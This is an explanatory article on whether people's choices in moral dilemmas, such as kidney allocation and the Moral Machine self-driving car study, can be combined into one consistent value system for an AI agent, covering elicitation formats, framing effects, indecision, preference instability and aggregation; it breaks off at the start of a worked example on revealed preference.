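# Can ethical preferences elicited through people's choices be combined into one consistent value system for an AI agent?

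## What does it mean to build an AI agent's values from people's choices?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. When those actions help some people but disadvantage others, the agent's designers have to give it a basis for deciding whose interests to put first. One proposal is to get that basis from the public. Researchers present people with hard cases, record which option each person picks, infer what that person values, and combine the results into a rule for the agent to follow. The first part of this work is called elicitation, which means getting people to reveal what they prefer or value, here mostly by asking them to choose between options.

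Two kinds of conflict complicate the proposal. One person's choices may be inconsistent, and people whose own choices are consistent may still disagree with each other. An agent allocating one kidney among several patients has to act despite these conflicts, so its designers settle both kinds, whether they mean to or not.

### The kidney case

Research on this proposal often uses kidney allocation as its test case. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a study of how people respond when they cannot decide between two patients, gives three reasons for using it: algorithms already influence who receives which organ, there are far fewer donors than patients, and deciding who should benefit is a serious ethical dilemma. A patient who misses out may get sicker or die while waiting.

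In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. Finding the best set of swaps is too complex for people to do by hand. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, note that exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms from AI research for this. Most working exchanges also attach a numerical weight to each possible transplant, and a committee often sets the weights ad hoc. The software therefore already contains value judgments, and the proposal is to base them on people's choices instead.

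Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about such decisions, using patients who differed on six features: years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, number of dependants, obesity, working hours and past serious crimes. The first three are enough to make a choice hard, as with these invented patients:

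| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Patient A would gain the most from the kidney, B has waited longest, and C has the most people to support. Anyone who cares about only one of these features can decide easily. Most interviewees cared about several things, and they found the decision harder when those things favoured different patients.

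### Why designers ask about cases

A designer could program an ethical theory instead of using people's choices, but philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered the question about ethical theory, 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32.1% favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, and 30.6% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Respondents could endorse more than one theory. Only 25.0% endorsed virtue ethics alone, and even fewer endorsed only deontology or only consequentialism.

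Even if people agreed on an ethical theory, somebody would still have to turn it into instructions. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using a list of rules. Applying a rule strictly sometimes produces an outcome that people find unacceptable, and sometimes the rules don't cover a case because the people who wrote them did not foresee it. The first problem could arise with a rule that gives kidneys to the patients who have waited longest. One person Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared about waiting time, but would still put a newly listed patient with one year to live ahead of somebody who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

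People also seem to be better at judging cases than at stating the rules behind their judgments. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put dilemmas to about 5,000 visitors to a website. In two of them, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most respondents (89%) thought a passenger may turn the train onto a side track where it will kill one person instead, but only 11% thought a man on a footbridge may shove somebody in front of the train to stop it. The pattern varied little with age, sex, education or religion, though the sample came mostly from English-speaking countries. When the researchers asked for reasons, most people failed to give any that could account for their judgments.

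The kidney interviews showed a milder version of the same gap. Many interviewees said that they were weighing features against each other, but when the interviewers asked for the weights, they could only say that one feature mattered more than another. A designer can't get a usable formula by asking such people for one, but can at least try to estimate it from their choices.

Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be mistaken about what they ought to do, so an agent does not become ethical just by learning what they choose.

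### Choices, preferences, values and policies

Researchers can observe a person's choices, such as picking patient A over patient B to receive a kidney. A question that asks someone to pick one of two options is called a pairwise comparison. Researchers treat the answer as evidence of an ethical preference, which is the person's ranking of options by what they think ought to happen. This can differ from what the person personally wants. A woman may badly want her brother to get a kidney and still think it ought to go to the stranger ahead of him. To elicit ethical preferences, Keswani and colleagues asked their interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing the allocation rules.

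Values are one step further removed from choices. Gabriel describes them, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, but adds that in practice designers can only work from people's beliefs about these facts. In the kidney interviews, the values included helping whoever gains most, meeting the most urgent need, benefiting more people, rewarding responsible behaviour, and fairness. The same feature of a patient could matter to interviewees because of different values. Some cared about years on the waiting list because they took a long wait as a sign of urgency, others because the patient had already suffered that long on dialysis, and others because they thought it unfair to let anyone jump the queue.

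A value system therefore includes a list of values, a judgment of how far each option serves each value, and the relative importance of the values. Researchers who work directly with value systems write the last two as mathematical functions. Two people who both care about urgency can disagree about whether B's seven years are a sign of it, or agree that they are but disagree about how much that should count against A's 25 years of life.

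The agent ultimately acts on a policy, a rule that determines what to do in every situation it may meet, including situations that nobody asked people about. Freedman and colleagues used eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs, so they could ask every participant about every pair. But six features with five possible levels each would make 15,625 profiles and about 122 million pairs. Nobody will compare that many pairs, so the policy has to extend a few dozen answers to cases that no participant has seen. One way to do this is to estimate the person's values.

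Consistency means, first, that a person's preferences contain no cycles. Someone choosing which of three patients should get a kidney has a cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever patient gets the kidney, that person would have preferred another. Consistency also means giving the same answer to the same question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tests this by repeating some comparisons between kidney patients across several sessions. A person's response instability is how often their answer changes. A person can meet one requirement and fail the other, for example by giving the same circular answers every week, or by having a cycle-free ranking on Monday and a different one on Friday. Consistency is also far from enough, since a person who always favours the richer patient meets both requirements.

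### Four things to combine

Aggregation means combining several judgments into one. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes aggregation over values, over uncertainty and over people, which are easy to confuse.

An agent aggregates over values to reach a single verdict. Giving the kidney to A serves one value well and another badly, so the agent has to combine the two into an overall assessment. The method of aggregation can change the verdict. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of an agent deciding whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child from a social network. If the agent counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. They show that the result can be a tie if the agent looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option.

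Aggregation over uncertainty deals with what the agent does not know. Patient A's 25 years are a forecast. Suppose that doctors see an 80% chance of 30 extra years and a 20% chance of 5. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25. Baum and Slavkovik extend this kind of sum to moral doubt, since an agent may also be unsure whether dependants should count at all. Their formula for the overall worth of an option *a* is

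u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here *c* runs over the possible states of the facts and *v* over the moral views under consideration. The term v(a, c) is the worth of option *a* according to view *v* if the facts are *c*, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that the agent assigns to *c* and *v* together. The sum only makes sense if the moral views measure worth on a common scale, which is a strong assumption.

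Aggregation over people, or social aggregation, takes several people's rankings and returns a winner, or a set of tied winners, for the group. It is hard to object to the condition that if everybody puts the same patient first, that patient should win. When people disagree, as they often do, Baum and Slavkovik argue that leaving a moral question to the group only moves the moral judgment into the choice of procedure.

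Their definition of social aggregation assumes that each person has a ranking without cycles, but someone who has just answered 28 comparisons may not have one. An earlier step therefore has to combine each person's repeated choices, contradictions included, into a single ranking or set of scores. This is a little like an election in which one voter has filled in all the ballots. But a method that suits a group of people who disagree may not suit one person whose conflicting answers might reflect a slip, a change of mind or real doubt.

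How much combining a designer has to do depends on whose values the agent is meant to have. "One consistent value system" may mean one per user. Baum and Slavkovik give the case of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block such images. Averaging that view with everyone else's would override the owner's choice on their own phone. A personal agent like this has to reconcile only one person's choices. A kidney programme needs one value system for everyone it serves, because each kidney can go to only one patient. It has to reconcile each person's choices and also combine them across people. Solving the personal case would leave that second, harder task undone.

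### From a question to a policy

Freedman and colleagues carried out the whole process as a proof of concept. They first asked 100 people which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. They built their eight profiles from the three most popular attributes, which were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of profiles. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness won 94.0% of comparisons. From the pooled answers, the researchers estimated a score for each profile with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. They then used the scores in the matching algorithm to break ties between solutions that gave the maximum number of transplants. In simulations, the exact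 scores had little effect beyond the order they gave the profiles, but using any such order sharply raised or lowered the chances of a transplant for patients in hard-to-match blood-type combinations.

The first of those steps had already limited what the policy could consider. Eighteen people said it ought to consider dependants and five said it ought not to, but that was too few for dependants to make the top three. The resulting policy would have ignored patient C's three dependants, and the 289 people who made the comparisons had no chance to object.

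Pooling everyone's answers also produces scores for a sort of average chooser, so disagreement between people looks the same as one person's wavering. An earlier proposal, made by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps people separate. They suggested describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collecting human judgments on them, and training a model to predict those judgments. Designers could then give an agent the values of one particular person or group, or they could model many people individually and let the models vote. A more cautious variant uses only the values that all of those people share. In a vote on patients A, B and C, each model predicts how its person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the recipient without anyone having to consult the people themselves.

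Conitzer and colleagues hoped that combining many people's choices might produce a system morally better than any individual, because one person's idiosyncratic mistakes would have little effect on the aggregate. That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but aggregation would preserve a prejudice that most of the voters share. They also saw that designers have to decide whether the system should predict human judgment or judge coherently, because people often answer differently when a researcher rewords the same dilemma. A system meant to predict should reproduce that inconsistency, while one meant to judge coherently may have to avoid it.

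The proposal did not settle how the voting should work. In a workshop paper the same year, Conitzer and two of his co-authors asked whose preferences should count, which voting rule to use, and how to remove "bias, prejudice, and confusion" from the judgments used as input. Conitzer quotes these questions in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, a later set of lecture slides.

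## What does a choice between two options reveal about a person's values, and what does it hide?

A model that votes on someone's behalf learns from that person's answers, and the answers depend partly on how researchers ask.

### Five ways of asking

The most common format is the forced pairwise comparison, in which participants must choose one of two options. Their answers show which option they prefer but not how strongly, so the data look the same whether a participant found the choice obvious or agonised over it.

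Some researchers add a "no preference" answer or let participants flip a coin. This separates people who have decided between the options from people who haven't. But it still groups together people who think the two patients are equally deserving, people who feel torn, and people who would rather not think about it.

Asking people to rank patients A, B and C yields three comparisons at once. But a ranking can't be circular, so this format hides cycles that separate comparisons would expose. Participants can instead divide 100 points among the patients. A split of 50, 45 and 5 gives the same ranking as 90, 6 and 4, but puts the first two patients much closer together. However, one person's 50 points may not mean the same as another's. Some people may also treat the points as a measure of merit, and others as chances in a lottery.

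Observing behaviour shows how people choose when the stakes are real, without relying on hypothetical questions. But few people ever have to decide who gets a kidney, and behaviour reflects self-interest and habit as well as ethical preferences.

None of these formats records a person's reasons. In dilemmas where killing one person saves several, psychologists often call the choice to kill "utilitarian", after the theory that people should maximise total welfare and count everyone equally. Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that ordinary morality explains this choice better. Ordinary morality also treats saving more lives as better, and it allows exceptions to the rule against harming people when a great deal is at stake. But it lets people put their own families first, which utilitarianism does not. An agent that inferred a utilitarian value system from these answers could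 therefore go badly wrong on questions about family.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known forced-choice study is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

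Each group had one to five characters of 20 types, among them babies, doctors, homeless people and dogs. A session had 13 dilemmas: one completely random, and two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

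Because the software varied the factors independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect by averaging over the others, a method called conjoint analysis. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. One side always survives, so they chose the young over the old roughly 75 times in 100. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for women, athletes and people of high status were weaker.

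Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which was largely Latin American. Countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters. Visitors' own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices.

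Like the pooled kidney scores, these averages can hide disagreement. The 49-point gap could come from nearly everyone leaning towards the young, or from a large group that always saves them and a smaller group that never does. Visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so the data can't show whether they would have given the same answer again. The sample was also self-selected, and the dilemmas left out risk, since every character's fate was certain.

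Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow the results. A German ethics commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. But other researchers later built a voting system from the Moral Machine's data, so it matters whether people's answers reflected the values they seemed to.

### When people may choose equal treatment

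Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom simpler policy questions, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. They gave some participants, chosen at random, a third option of treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% of those with the third option preferred equal treatment.

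Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method affects the answers, but thought the new question was loaded because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that an equally accurate third option would have had the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

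The reply also argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. It also presented new data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The slider settings confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality. Only social status showed a clear mismatch, with visitors favouring high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly setting the slider to equality. Each slider started roughly at the position implied by the visitor's own choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. However, the pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider in question.

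A car instructed to "treat them equally" still has no rule for what to do when it has to hit somebody. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore gave 102 participants a third option that named a definite rule. Participants chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to pick at random, and 61% when it was to alternate between victims. Support for the third option was again high when the potential victims differed in gender, at 90%, but was only 41% when they differed in age.

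The answers about age varied a great deal with the format:

| How researchers asked | Answers about young and old |
|---|---|
| Forced choice between two accidents (Awad and colleagues) | Young characters spared 49 points more often |
| Policy question with a "treat equally" option (Bigman and Gray) | 77.3% chose equal treatment |
| The same, with more neutral wording (Bigman and Gray) | 61.1% chose equal treatment |
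| Slider with equality at the midpoint (Awad and colleagues) | Most common answer favoured the young |
| Third option naming a definite rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% chose the impartial rule, 59% saved the young |

In every format that allowed equal treatment of men and women, most people, or at least the largest group, wanted it, so the forced choice was misleading on gender. Depending on how the question about age was worded, a designer could get a policy that favours children or one that ignores age, and in either case could say in good faith that the public had chosen it.

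### Many value systems fit the same choices

The designer also decides which features people compare. Bigman and Gray point out that the Moral Machine tested social status but not race. If it had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the pooled answers might have shown a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants racist cars. If a kidney profile omits age, though, participants may guess it from the years of life a patient would gain, and the apparent weight of those years will then partly reflect attitudes to age.

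Even when the features are right, different weights can produce the same choices. A participant might prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. One value system that fits these choices gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and one for each year waited. Another gives one point per year gained and three per dependant. The two systems disagree about patients D and E, who would both gain 10 years. D has waited six years and has no dependants, while E has waited two years and has two dependants. The first system favours D by 16 points to 12, and the second favours E by 16 to 10.

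| Value system | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained and waiting time | 26 | 22 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Years gained and dependants | 28 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 16 |

Both rank A, B and C in the same order but rank D and E differently. A designer who had only the first three answers would have no basis for choosing between the two. More questions would settle this case, but they would not help if the participant's values don't have the form of a weighted sum. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney patients, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in another way that simple weights do not capture.

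### Separating values from mistakes

People sometimes choose against their values because they are tired, misread the question or have prejudices they would disown. The examples so far leave out these errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't show which part of a choice comes from values and which from error.

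They describe a person as having two parts. A reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and slips. Together they produce the policy π that an observer sees:

p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's behaviour, π, and wants to find their values, R. Behaviour alone does not determine R, because for any behaviour and any values, some planner (a rule that turns values into behaviour) produces that behaviour from those values. The proof is short, since one can define a planner that produces π regardless of the values.

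Take a participant, Ruth, who always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest. Here are three explanations:

- Ruth values long waits, and always chooses the best option by her own values.
- Ruth values short waits, and always chooses the worst option by her own values.
- Ruth values nothing here, and picks the larger number out of habit.

All three explanations predict every choice Ruth makes. But an agent acting on the values they attribute to her would give the kidney to the longest-waiting patient under the first, the newest patient under the second, and any patient under the third. Asking Ruth about more patients won't show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, adds that theories with identical predictions keep the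 same relative probability no matter how much data comes in.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not single out the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Any such program also generates the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three strange-looking explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds very little to the behaviour. A realistic account of Ruth, with her particular biases, would take more code. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost no code, so for any realistic account there is an equally simple one with the opposite values. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, since program length depends on the programming language, and they call these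 results "semi-formal".

Their conclusion is that designers need what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or reasoning that observation can't supply. Modest ones go a long way. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two patients, and β measures how reliably the person follows them. If the scores differ by 1 and β is 1, the person picks the higher-scoring patient about 73% of the time. Reversing the signs of β and of both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the same choices fit two opposite sets of values. Requiring β to be positive removes this ambiguity. It assumes that people are more likely to choose the option they value more, which seems safe for most people most of the time.

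The assumption accounts for random slips but not for errors that always go the same way, which the model treats as values. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work that handles these errors by specifying a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, and estimating it together with the preferences. They also note that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests that humans share many of the necessary assumptions.

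Visitors to the Moral Machine made choices that favoured executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggested in their reply that this may reflect an implicit bias, and that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. The choices could not have shown that, and the evidence came from sliders that visitors used to state their preferences explicitly. It counts only if one assumes that people's explicit statements are a better guide to their values than their clicks. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about ethics as well as psychology.

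### Values that concern the whole policy

Another reason equal treatment is hard to detect in single choices is that it concerns how a policy treats many cases together. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study a person who has several such priorities and prove that some of them can be impossible to detect from pairwise answers.

In their simplest example, an egalitarian wants Ann and Ben to get one food parcel each, so the first parcel should go to whoever won't get the second. Asked who should get the first without being told who will get the second, the egalitarian has equal reason to choose Ann or Ben, and any other priority, however weak, decides the answer.

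Suppose the egalitarian gives 99% of the weight to equality and 1% to helping family, and Ann is a relative. The egalitarian will lean towards Ann on both parcels. A standard model can fit these answers perfectly by putting all the weight on family, which leads to a policy of giving Ann both parcels. By the egalitarian's own weights, this policy scores 0.01, while giving each recipient one parcel scores 0.995. Flanigan and Si show that no method of analysing the answers can fix this. In such cases, the weight on equality could be anything from zero to just under 100% without changing the pattern of answers, no matter how many times the researcher asks every possible pairwise question.

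The evidence cancels out completely only in a symmetrical case like this one. In less symmetrical cases some evidence remains, but a standard model can produce the wrong answer from it. Someone who wants Ann to get slightly more than half of the parcels over time may choose her each time, and the model will again give her all of them.

The proof assumes that a person answering one question doesn't distinguish among the ways the policy might handle other cases, but real participants might. For example, someone who has just given a parcel to Ann might give the next one to Ben to even things up. These answers carry information about equality, but they look inconsistent under a model that scores each option separately. Flanigan and Si note that priorities of this kind can even produce cycles. So some people whose answers seem incoherent may have a coherent view of the whole policy that they can't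 express one case at a time. The researchers propose asking people for their priorities directly and interpreting the comparisons in that light.

### When people cannot decide

People can also be unable to answer because their values conflict. Flanigan and Si reread transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. They distinguish conflict, when there are strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, when there are hardly any on either.

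Forcing undecided people to choose can change who wins if they don't choose at random. Suppose that out of 16 people, six favour patient X, two favour Y and eight are undecided. If the eight choose at random, X wins by about ten votes to six, but if enough of them choose Y, Y wins. *Indecision Modeling* tested whether undecided people choose at random, using 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 62 participants could choose to flip a coin, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. The results ruled out random choice.

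The damage done by making undecided people choose depends on how they make the choice. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision by flipping a coin, by following their most important priority, or by favouring the patient most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights reached 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the typical difference in value between the best and worst options. In the worst cases, which matter in a kidney programme because each one affects a patient, the loss was 17% to 39%, and it was largest when people favoured patients like themselves.

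Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. In one typical setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was about a tenth of the error with forced answers. An "undecided" answer shows that the two options are close, or that they differ little on anything the person cares about. It made almost no difference whether the simulated people could distinguish conflict from indifference. They reported their indecision honestly, but real participants may answer "undecided" to avoid a hard question.

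Using language models in place of human participants would lose much of this information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on choices about who should receive a kidney. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, but at most 6% of any model's did. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Further training on a small number of human decisions helped but did not fully reproduce human uncertainty.

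### Choosing the next question

Since participants will answer only a few dozen questions, it makes sense to choose them well. In active learning, a program updates its estimate of a person's values after each answer and then selects the question that should be most informative. The two value systems in the table above agree about A and C but disagree about D and E, so a program would ask about D and E to distinguish them, and one reliable answer would be enough.

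Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated participants to test when active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, works better than asking random questions. One of their two methods, which tracks the uncertainty in its estimates, worked well for people who were inconsistent only when two options were close. It also recovered quickly when a person's preferences changed partway through, if there were few features. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they had chosen questions based on answers that no longer applied.

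Active learning also loses its advantage when the program is built on a wrong model of how people decide. If a person follows a short series of yes-or-no rules but the program fits a weighted sum, it will find the best weighted sum and still predict badly. This is a realistic worry because many of the kidney interviewees used thresholds.

The most informative questions are often near-ties, where a person is most likely to feel torn. A program that selects such questions and forces an answer may therefore collect the judgments in which people have least confidence. An "undecided" option makes the most sense here, and Flanigan and Si caution that its benefits may be smaller when questions are chosen at random. Data from active learning also depend on the model used to select the questions, so a designer who later adopts a better model of moral judgment may have to question people again.

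## How consistent are one person's ethical choices?

A person may give different answers when questioned again, and even the answers from a single sitting may not fit one ranking. Researchers test for these two problems separately.

### Asking the same question again

The participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered the list of features to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the second and larger of two studies, the six comparisons appeared twice per session, so someone who attended all ten sessions answered each one 20 times.

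The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their own more frequent answer:

stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer / times they answered the question

Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable, and the other 20% is their response instability. Stability can't fall below 50%, because the more frequent of two answers always makes up at least half. A score in the eighties is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who flipped a coin every time would average about 62% over ten repetitions, since one side usually comes up more often by luck.

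The second study's results cover 52 people who answered at least 300 questions. Six comparisons were repeated. Three were easy, with over 99% of all answers favouring the same patient, and average stability on these was 99.0% to 99.6%. The other three were contested, and average stability on them was 85.8% to 87.9%. In one contested comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. The answers split 53 to 47. Individual stability on contested comparisons ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

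Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with a similar design, using eight patient features. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The analysis excluded another 823 people who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, so the results describe only people who were willing to return repeatedly.

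People's answers to other moral questions are similarly unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again six to eight days later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of participants changed their rating from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, and more than half of the participants made at least one.

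These percentages are not directly comparable with the kidney figures, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared two answers with each other, while the kidney researchers compared each answer with the person's usual one. Someone with a steady 86% chance of choosing patient A will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). For the participants as a group, the figure is nearer 20%, because some people never changed their answer. By this measure, the contested kidney comparisons were about as unstable as the least stable of the six dilemmas.

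### When the fitted model changes

A designer is more interested in the model fitted to all of a person's answers than in any single answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* therefore fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice in every possible comparison. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of comparisons on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Taken at face value, this means people agree with their own earlier choices only slightly more than with other people's.

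Sixty answers are few for fitting a model, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the person never wavered. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated participants who always applied the same rules in the same order, starting with time on the waiting list. Models fitted to different sessions of these participants agreed on only 88.6% of comparisons, so fitting could account for a little over half of the 20-point shortfall, and people's inconsistency for the rest. The comparison with strangers used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which had far more data and less fitting error. Using the same amount of data for both comparisons would probably show a wider gap between same-person and different-person agreement.

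Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session, and corrected the agreement between models for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability tended to be lower for sessions further apart in time. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but fitting error alone would not be expected to make agreement decline with time.

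They found further signs of drift when they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. Among the 153 people who scored low on both response stability and model stability, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training. If these people's answers had only varied randomly around fixed priorities, the model would have been equally inaccurate on all the later sessions.

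### Order and wording

People may also change their answers because of a detail that should make no difference, such as a question's position in a series. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman used the runaway-train dilemmas, in which most people accept switching the train to another track but not pushing someone in front of it. Academics were more likely to judge the two cases alike if they read the pushing case first. The order affected their judgments of switching more than their judgments of pushing.

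The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. A designer who asked people for their principles instead of their choices might therefore run into the same problem.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophical training and reflection reduce the effects of order and wording on people's judgments. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce either effect. Philosophers, including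 those who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were just as susceptible as the other participants. Because the delay was so short, the study leaves open whether a day of discussion would help.

Order effects could come from reasoning. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and so judge it more harshly. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions in this way, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* disputes this interpretation. Even if they are right, someone whose verdict depends on which case came first has no single verdict for a model to learn.

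The best-known example of a wording effect comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were saving 200 for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same certain option as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

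*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on this kind of positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a separate group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals being less likely to publish small studies with weak results. The typical effect is therefore real but much smaller than in the disease example.

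Comparing separate groups can't show how many people would change their answer if they saw both wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four types of framing on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. In the kidney studies, the wording stayed the same but the layout changed between repetitions, so the instability figures already include any effect of layout.

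### Do the answers fit one ranking?

A person can also contradict themselves even if no question is repeated. Economists test for this with the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they consider X at least as good as Y. They violate the axiom if they ever choose Y when they could have had X and something more.

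Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to a moral question. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country certain to win a war should end it. Bombing the enemy's civilians would bring a quicker surrender and save soldiers on both sides. Each participant saw 21 scenarios, which differed in the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. In 15, participants could choose a compromise that sacrificed only some of the civilians.

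Here are two simplified scenarios of this kind, with lives in millions:

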